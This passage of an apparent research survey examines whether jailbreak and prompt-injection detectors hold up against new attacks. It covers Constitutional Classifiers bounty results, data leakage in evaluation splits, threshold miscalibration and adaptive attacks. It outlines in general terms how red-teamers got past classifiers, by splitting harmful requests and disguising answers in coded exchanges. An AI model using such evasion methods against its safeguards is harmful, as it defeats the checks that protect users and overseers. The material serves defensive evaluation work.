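| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 60.96 | 70.00 | 99.21 |
| Help with gambling | 52.42 | 59.97 | 98.61 |
| Role-play | 84.13 | 87.33 | 98.44 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 57.95 | 68.67 | 97.00 |

Training on earlier threats raised the guard's score on the next one by 3 to 11 points, and training on that threat itself added another 11 to 74. The guard therefore improved mostly by training on each threat after it appeared. The table probably understates how well the guard generalised, because Sangfor started an update only when the guard had let something through, so new attacks that it already caught are not in the table. Three of the six threats are new kinds of harmful content rather than new jailbreak methods.

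In Ming and colleagues' tests, AdaptiveGuard's novelty check never triggered on the two misinformation threats among those three, because the prompts looked ordinary. Sangfor relies on customers and staff to notice many such gaps. Ming and colleagues keep the human confirmation step partly to make it harder for an attacker to corrupt the training data. Their system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it provides no evidence about multi-turn attacks.

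Recognising that an attack is new remains difficult even with many examples of it. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, monitor a stream of attack prompts and raise an alarm when no known attack method explains the recent ones. One version of their monitor recognised 64.8% of unseen sources. The other recognised 45.8%, but an attacker's earlier method stops affecting its decisions after 12 new prompts. Adding either monitor to an existing guard stopped a further 7 to 10 percentage points of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have succeeded. An attacker who needs only a few prompts could finish before the monitor raises an alarm.

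### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are designed to stop universal jailbreaks, which make a model answer nearly every harmful question in some field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts from a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of school chemistry but forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

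A language model without refusal training writes questions and answers for each category. The team then translates, rewords and disguises them using known jailbreak techniques, and has a model write further attacks from descriptions of such techniques. One classifier checks the prompt, and another scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway. Written rules make it easy to cover new subjects, but the disguises in the training data still come mostly from known attacks.

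The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively participated. Participants could earn up to $15,000 per report for getting it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team estimates the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model, although nine answered more than six.

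The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical to deploy. A later version, built to block information about chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. It blocked 95% of held-out jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. But the red-teamers had attacked the prototype, not this version, so the paper doesn't show how well the more practical system withstands human attackers.

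### What further testing found

Sharma and colleagues expected that continued testing would probably reveal weaknesses, and it did. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a more practical system of the same design, which refused 0.073% of live traffic. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk attacks, meaning those that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Four of these attacks got answers to all eight questions, and the people who found them reported spending 27 hours on average.

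Some attacks broke up the harmful request so that the prompt classifier did not recognise it. Others disguised the answer to look harmless to a classifier that could not see the prompt. Both ideas were already known, and the developers had even trained the original prompt classifier to block attempts to set up a coded exchange. Attackers therefore needed only new versions of a familiar method to get through.

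Cunningham and colleagues responded with a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt, then reduced the computation the system needs in two steps. The table compares the four systems.

| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks | High-risk attacks per 100,000 attempts | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 4 |
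| One classifier for both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0 |
| A probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system and found one high-risk vulnerability. The system flagged 0.05% of requests in a month-long trial on live traffic.

The trend is encouraging, but it is based on few successful attacks. If the last system had been as weak as the first, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time, assuming that the finds are independent. The team also changed the exercise for the last two systems, replacing four of the questions, giving participants practice material and increasing the rewards for universal jailbreaks. These changes should have helped the attackers, so they probably don't explain the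 lower rates.

### What a time-limited exercise can miss

A bounty programme may end before anyone finds the best attack, and the most capable attackers may never join. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Participants found none for the fourth system either, but that can't show that none exists.

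Payment rules can also distort the results. In the 2025 exercise, participants earned their reward once an answer reached half the detail of an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to look for anything stronger. Sharma and colleagues found that participants with the most successful reports had mainly exploited the scoring, for example by getting very long answers that happened to mention many of the expected points.

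The developers reply in part that the exercise was generous to attackers, who knew how the system was built and were told which of their answers had passed. A malicious user would often lack the knowledge to judge which answers would pass. Cunningham and colleagues also report how long attacks took to find and how often attempts succeeded, which shows how hard the system is to break without implying that it is invulnerable. A successful jailbreak may also make the model less useful. Two attacks of the kind that beat the earlier design cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. However, Cunningham and colleagues accept that attackers can probably find versions that reduce the model's performance less.

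This supports the claim that the classifiers make attacks harder. Whether they make them hard enough depends on the attacker, and a bounty programme provides little evidence about a well-funded group with months to spare.

### Slow drift and determined attackers

After nine months without an update, Piet and colleagues' detector still caught 94.5% of jailbreaks. Yet people who set out to beat Anthropic's earlier classifiers found universal jailbreaks after an average of 27 hours. These results are compatible because the attackers were different. The jailbreaks recorded over time were ones that many users copied from one another without trying to avoid a detector, while the red-team results show the best that motivated people could do against a defence they knew about.

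A low average miss rate offers little protection against an attacker who can try many different attacks. If each of 20 unrelated attacks has a 5.5% chance of getting past a detector, someone who tries all 20 has a 68% chance of getting at least one through. They can then reuse it until the developer notices.

Retraining suits gradual drift, because an update can arrive before a new template has spread widely. Against a determined attacker, it limits how long a jailbreak keeps working but doesn't prevent the first success. Evidence from malware detection suggests developers need to work on the two problems separately. *REPLICANT* (2026) finds that keeping up with drift and resisting deliberate evasion are "largely orthogonal", and that no earlier strategy it tested improved both over three years.

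## How to split an evaluation so that it does not overstate robustness

A test on held-out attacks overstates robustness when the training and test sets share something that a new attack would lack, a problem known as leakage. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a survey of research on language models and security, found data leakage in more than 20% of papers and likely leakage in another 20% or more. Only about a fifth of these papers discussed the problem openly.

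### What leaks across each split

The table lists the usual splits, roughly from the easiest test to the hardest.

| Split | What training and test can still share | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | Near-copies, requests, templates and sources | The defence works on more of the same data |
| By request | Templates and methods | Known templates fail when they carry new requests |
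| By template | The family's method and the program that wrote the prompts | New wordings of a known method fail |
| By family | Requests, harmless prompts, formatting and closely related methods | Some methods absent from training fail |
| By dataset | Well-known methods, and public templates copied between datasets | The defence works on a source with its own topics and format |
| By date | Older attacks that are still in circulation | The defence works on the attacks that spread next, for as long as the record lasts |

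A strict test combines several splits, because a new dataset can contain old attack templates and a new attack family can use old requests. For example, the test can hold out an attack family together with its requests and the dataset it came from.

### Copies, templates and generators

A random split can leave overlap between training and test data even after identical rows are removed. *NeuroArmor* (2026), which presents a jailbreak defence, uses 70% of its prompts for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, with no row in more than one set. Even so, 18% of the held-out prompts exactly match an entry that the defence stored while processing its training prompts.

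Paraphrases of training prompts are harder to find than exact copies. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) checks each dataset for runs of 13 tokens that also occur in the training data, then uses a language model to look for training prompts with nearly the same meaning. A dataset qualifies only if each check flags at most 5% of its prompts. AdvBench passes the first check but fails the second, because about 15% of its prompts are near-paraphrases of training prompts.

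If one prompt from a template appears in the training data, the template's other prompts are no longer new either. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) first removed 194 test prompts that overlapped with its models' training data. It then removed every template that had lost a prompt, 18 out of 114. This took out another 46 prompts, which a filter that checked prompts one at a time would have kept.

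Different templates may still come from the same generator, meaning the program or procedure that produced them. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, examined PIGuard, a prompt-injection detector whose training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, a benchmark of injections hidden in emails, tables and code answers. BIPIA divides its attack strings into a training half and a test half, and no string from the test half appeared in PIGuard's training data. At a false positive rate of 1%, PIGuard caught 97.9% of attacks from both halves combined and 95.1% of those from the test half alone, so detection was only slightly lower on new strings. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does simulated office, travel and banking tasks, PIGuard caught 2.1% of attacks.

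Liu's explanation is that both halves of BIPIA came from the same generator and sat in the same kinds of document. A second comparison supports this. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attacks in another collection, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. Liu placed all 62 inside product records returned by a simulated shop. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the records containing attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. Nine attacks are a small sample, but training on an attack's text gave no visible advantage when the surrounding input was unfamiliar. A test that holds out attack strings should therefore also hold out the kind of input that contains them.

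### Families, datasets and dates

A split by attack family depends on how researchers define the families. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) merged twenty public collections of prompt injections into 444,498 distinct instructions and labelled thousands of them by how they were built. Most of the labelled instructions combined several techniques, so a family with a new name may share most of its techniques with families in the training data.

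Automatic sorting of prompts solves only part of this problem. Ordinary text-comparison models group prompts mainly by meaning, so they could put two unrelated attack methods together because the prompts request the same thing. When Damianakis and Psounis instructed such a model to represent how a prompt is built, the resulting groups matched the researchers' labels about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, so a person still has to check the groups.

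Leaving whole datasets out of training is a stricter test, and it lowered the AUC of Fomin's probes by 8 to 16.5 points. But a detector's result on one held-out dataset is a poor guide to its result on another. Liu ranked fifteen detectors by how many injections they caught on each of three benchmarks. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. One detector, Prismor, caught 72.2% of injections on AgentDojo and 15.2% on τ-bench.

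A detector can still do well on datasets absent from its training data. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, caught 82.2% and 100% of the attacks, and Liu's audit found none of those attacks in its training data. The detector had trained on injections planted in documents and tool outputs, which resemble what an agent reads.

Splitting attacks by date is the closest test of whether a defence holds against later attacks, but the earlier and later groups may also differ in other ways. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tests a defence for models that read images against eleven attacks, four of which came after the defence's prompts were finalised. All four delivered the request through an image, while five of the seven earlier attacks used text, so a difference between the groups could come from the format instead of the date. The paper therefore also compares image attacks alone.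 Its main result holds in both the earlier and later groups for eight of ten guard-model pairs.

Old attacks can also return. In the jailbreaks recorded by Piet and colleagues, the same templates recur for months, so a test on later prompts needs a separate figure for templates that first appeared after the cut-off.

### Harmless prompts from the same source

A detector can score well by exploiting incidental differences between attacks and harmless prompts. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) demonstrates this on AgentDojo with a simple classifier trained on only seven numbers, four for how far the conversation has got and three for the length of the prompt and tool outputs. Without access to the text or the model's activations, the classifier reaches an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 on applications that also appeared in training, because AgentDojo inserts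 injections at predictable moments and the injections make the tool output longer.

The paper then compares each attack with a "clean twin", the same conversation without the injected text. In this comparison, the classifier's AUC falls to between 0.65 and 0.75. Probes trained on activations do better, with a median AUC of 0.87 on familiar applications and 0.90 on new ones. The probes had learned something about injections, but less than their AUC of 0.97 to 1.00 on the standard test suggests.

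PIGuard's training data contained 31% of BIPIA's clean emails, so a test needs new harmless prompts as well as new attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors on harmless prompts about security and similar subjects, taken from public collections. A detector with an F1 score above 0.98 on the ordinary held-out test flagged about a third of them. Training on harmless prompts written to resemble attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on the benchmark's own prompts of that kind, but most false alarms on the public prompts remained. Shire and Kim deliberately chose difficult prompts, so the false-alarm rate would be lower in ordinary use.

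A detector's false positive rate depends on the form of harmless text as well as its subject. In Liu's tests, one of ProtectAI's detectors flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo. An agent that stopped whenever the detector raised an alarm would have failed 69.1% of its tasks even when no attack was present. A developer should therefore measure false positives on the kind of text the system will process.

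### Choices made with the test attacks in view

Test attacks can influence a defence without entering its training data. Developers fit a defence to the test attacks when they try several layers, thresholds or training settings and keep whichever does best on those attacks. Zou and colleagues, for example, chose the settings for circuit breakers using HarmBench's validation prompts, and five of their final test attacks also came from HarmBench.

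Suppose a developer tests a probe at each of 20 layers, and its true detection rate is 80% at every layer. With 100 test attacks, each measured rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 measured rates will average about 87%, even though all the layers are equally good. In practice the errors are correlated because every probe faces the same attacks, so the overestimate is usually smaller.

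This calculation assumes that the test attacks are typical of later ones. If they are not, choosing on the test data can hide more, as Bhatti and Vaddina found for safety routers in *False Floors* (2026). A router sends each request to one of several models. Researchers often compare it with the single model that did best on the test data, although no operator could know in advance which model that would be.

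Bhatti and Vaddina measured the effect of this hindsight using 393 harmful requests in seven categories. They compared the model that did best on the test requests with the model that did best on the training requests. The table shows how much more often the second model gave harmful answers.

| Models to choose from | Random split | Whole categories held out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 points | 4.5 points |
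| 44 | 3.0 points | 11.3 points |

Among 44 models tested with whole categories held out, the one chosen with hindsight gave no harmful answers to the test requests, while the one an operator could have chosen without hindsight gave them 11.3% of the time. A classifier used to predict which requests would lead to harm had an AUC of 0.856 with random splits and 0.651 with whole categories held out.

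These groups are categories of request, not attack families, so the figures may not carry over to jailbreak defences. The figures are also sensitive to the data and the judge. For pairs of models, removing copyright requests cut the difference between the two splits from 4.1 points to 1.1. Using only one of the two judges cut the 11.3-point figure to 1.2. Three of seven safety datasets met the criterion the researchers had registered in advance.

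Bhatti and Vaddina add that a random split is fair if future requests will come from the same categories as past ones. Likewise, a random split of attacks gives a reasonable estimate of how a filter will handle future copies of known jailbreaks, but not of how it will handle a new method.

### Thresholds and confidence under attack shift

A threshold needs its own test because an operator has to set it before new attacks arrive. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set a threshold for each of three released detectors so that each flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in a collection of direct injections (attacks typed straight into the prompt). He then applied the same thresholds to other material. Each pair of figures gives the share of attacks missed, then the share of harmless inputs flagged.

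| Test material | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86 million parameters) | Prompt Guard 2 (22 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections, used to set the threshold | 54.8%, 1.0% | 53.2%, 1.0% | 83.7%, 1.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6%, 1.3% | 1.0%, 16.6% | 8.3%, 19.6% |
| Scams and misinformation hidden in documents | 65.0%, 39.7% | 21.7%, 14.5% | 90.0%, 2.7% |
| Hidden instructions that change the task | 69.3%, 39.7% | 69.3%, 14.5% | 96.7%, 2.7% |
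| Harmless prompts with words typical of attacks | No attacks, 46.0% | No attacks, 19.2% | No attacks, 13.0% |

The detectors missed more than half of the attacks even on the material used to set the threshold. On other material, the false positive rate was often far above 1%, so the miss rates in different rows are not directly comparable.

A detector may miss many attacks because its threshold is in the wrong place or because it cannot distinguish attacks from harmless text. ProtectAI's detector could not distinguish harmless documents from those with hidden instructions that change the task. Its AUC was 0.424, worse than guessing, and resetting its threshold to flag only 1% of the harmless documents raised its miss rate to 99.3%. A language model acting as judge missed 80.5% of the same attacks at the threshold carried over from direct injections, but its AUC was 0.909 and it flagged only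 0.1% of the harmless documents. A lower threshold would help the judge catch more attacks, though the AUC alone does not show how many more.

Biswas also examined calibration, or how well scores match actual frequencies. If a detector is calibrated, about 80% of the inputs that score 0.8 are attacks. The usual error measure groups inputs by score, finds the difference between each group's average score and its share of attacks, and averages these differences over all inputs. On hidden scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had a low overall error of 0.062. On the attacks alone, its error was 0.907 because they received an average score of only 0.093.

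The first figure is low mainly because the test contained 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. A detector that scored every input 0 would have an error of only 60/838, or 0.072. The second figure is also flawed, because even a calibrated detector gives some attacks low scores. The tested detector still caught 78% of the attacks because its threshold was only 0.004. Its scores were useful for ranking inputs but not as probabilities.

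The attacks that the three detectors missed scored very close to zero. Biswas acknowledges that this is partly built into the measurement, because an attack counts as missed only if it scores below a threshold that is itself near zero. Even so, an operator who sends borderline cases to a person for review would not send these, because their scores are not borderline.

### Ten families with 1,000 prompts each

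The number of prompts in a test can make the result look far more certain than it is. Suppose a developer tests a defence on ten held-out families with 1,000 prompts each. It stops every attack from nine families and none from the tenth, so it blocks 90% of the 10,000 prompts. If the prompts were independent, the standard error would be:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003

Every prompt in a family has the same outcome, so the developer has observed only ten independent results, and the worst family is at 0%. Treating the prompts as independent would give a 95% interval of 90% plus or minus 0.6 points, which is too narrow.

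Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error for questions that come in groups. Give each blocked prompt a score of 1 and each successful attack a score of 0, so that the average is 0.9. Within each family, add up the differences from the average, and square the total. Each of the nine blocked families contributes (1,000 × 0.1)², or 10,000, and the tenth contributes (1,000 × −0.9)², or 810,000. The clustered standard error is then:

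√(9 × 10,000 + 810,000) / 10,000 = 0.095

This is more than 30 times the first figure. The effect is smaller when outcomes within a group vary. In Miller's example from a real reading test, allowing for groups roughly tripled the standard error.

The new interval runs from 71% to 109%, which is impossible because a rate cannot exceed 100%. The formula relies on an approximation that needs many groups, and *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows in simulations that such intervals are unreliable for small tests, with or without the correction for groups. With ten families, it is better to count the families that got through. One of the ten did, which gives an exact 95% interval of 0.3% to 44.5% for the share of all such families that would get through.

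Now suppose the defence had stopped all ten. The ordinary formula would give a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. Instead, let p be the share of families that can get through. The chance that ten families drawn at random all fail is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this to 5% gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

The 95% upper bound is therefore 26%, despite a perfect score on 10,000 prompts. Adding more prompts from the same families would not lower it. To get the bound below 5%, a developer would need to test 59 families with no failures. The nearly perfect result in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* covers only four families, for which the same calculation gives an upper bound of 53%.

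Even these bounds assume that the tested families are a random sample of future families. Published families are often variants of one another, so ten named families may represent fewer than ten independent methods. Later attackers will also know which methods have stopped working.

### Why no split measures an adaptive attacker

Even with the strictest split, the result is an average over attacks that nobody designed to beat this particular defence. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure and needs only one success, so the result can still overstate robustness.

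The mix of attacks may change too. Damianakis and Psounis compared common benchmarks with LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people tried to get prompt injections past an email assistant's defences. The contestants favoured attack-building methods that the benchmarks underrepresent.

Nasr and colleagues defeated twelve published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of them. Nasr and colleagues argue that an evaluation can never prove a defence robust, only show that serious attempts to break it failed.

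A static test can still measure protection against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers, provided that its prompts resemble the ones they use. Many attackers only copy a published prompt, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can block some attacks of this kind. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) limits its claim to new unsafe inputs from people who are not adapting to the detector.

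The test attacks also have to work. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that a static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, so any defence tested on that model would have looked excellent. To check this, Biswas ran hidden injections against a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 41% succeeded. Attacks missed by the larger Prompt Guard 2 model succeeded about as often as those it caught (44% and 37%, with overlapping margins of error), so its misses can't be dismissed as attacks that would have failed anyway.

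### A reporting protocol

Before training, the developer decides what to hold out:

1. Group the attacks by template, generator and family, and keep each group on one side of the split.
2. Leave out each family in turn, with its requests and, where possible, its dataset.
3. Set aside several further families and datasets, along with harmless text from the intended use, until the defence is finished.
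4. Add attacks that first appeared after the defence was complete, and check that they do not also differ from the earlier ones in format or language.

Before opening the material set aside in step 3, the developer fixes everything that could be adjusted to suit it:

1. Write down what counts as an attack. Biswas left out BIPIA's hidden requests for harmless, unrelated tasks, on the ground that a detector may be right to ignore them. Liu counted them as attacks, and every detector except PIGuard caught at most 39%.
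2. Choose the layer, the training settings and the threshold using other data. Repeat the training, because Shire and Kim's procedure chose thresholds from 0.01 to 0.904 for the same detector in five runs.
3. Name the judge and its definition of success, since *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* warns that an attack's apparent strength can depend substantially on the judge.
4. Set the number of attempts per prompt. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), nearly one prompt in five received both the lowest and the highest possible score across ten answers.
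5. Publish the split with checksums, short codes that reveal any later change to the files.

The report then gives these figures:

- The result for every family, the worst result, and the number of families as well as prompts.
- An interval that treats the family as the unit.
- Each attack's success rate without the defence.
- The share of attacks caught at a stated low false positive rate, using the threshold fixed in advance, and the false positive rate that this threshold actually produced on harmless text from the intended use.
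- The results of adaptive attacks, including what the attackers knew and how much time and computation they had.

An honest summary of the ten-family example would be that the defence stopped nine of ten held-out families and none of the attacks from the tenth. If nobody had tried to adapt an attack to the defence, the summary would also include that its resistance to adapted attacks is unknown.
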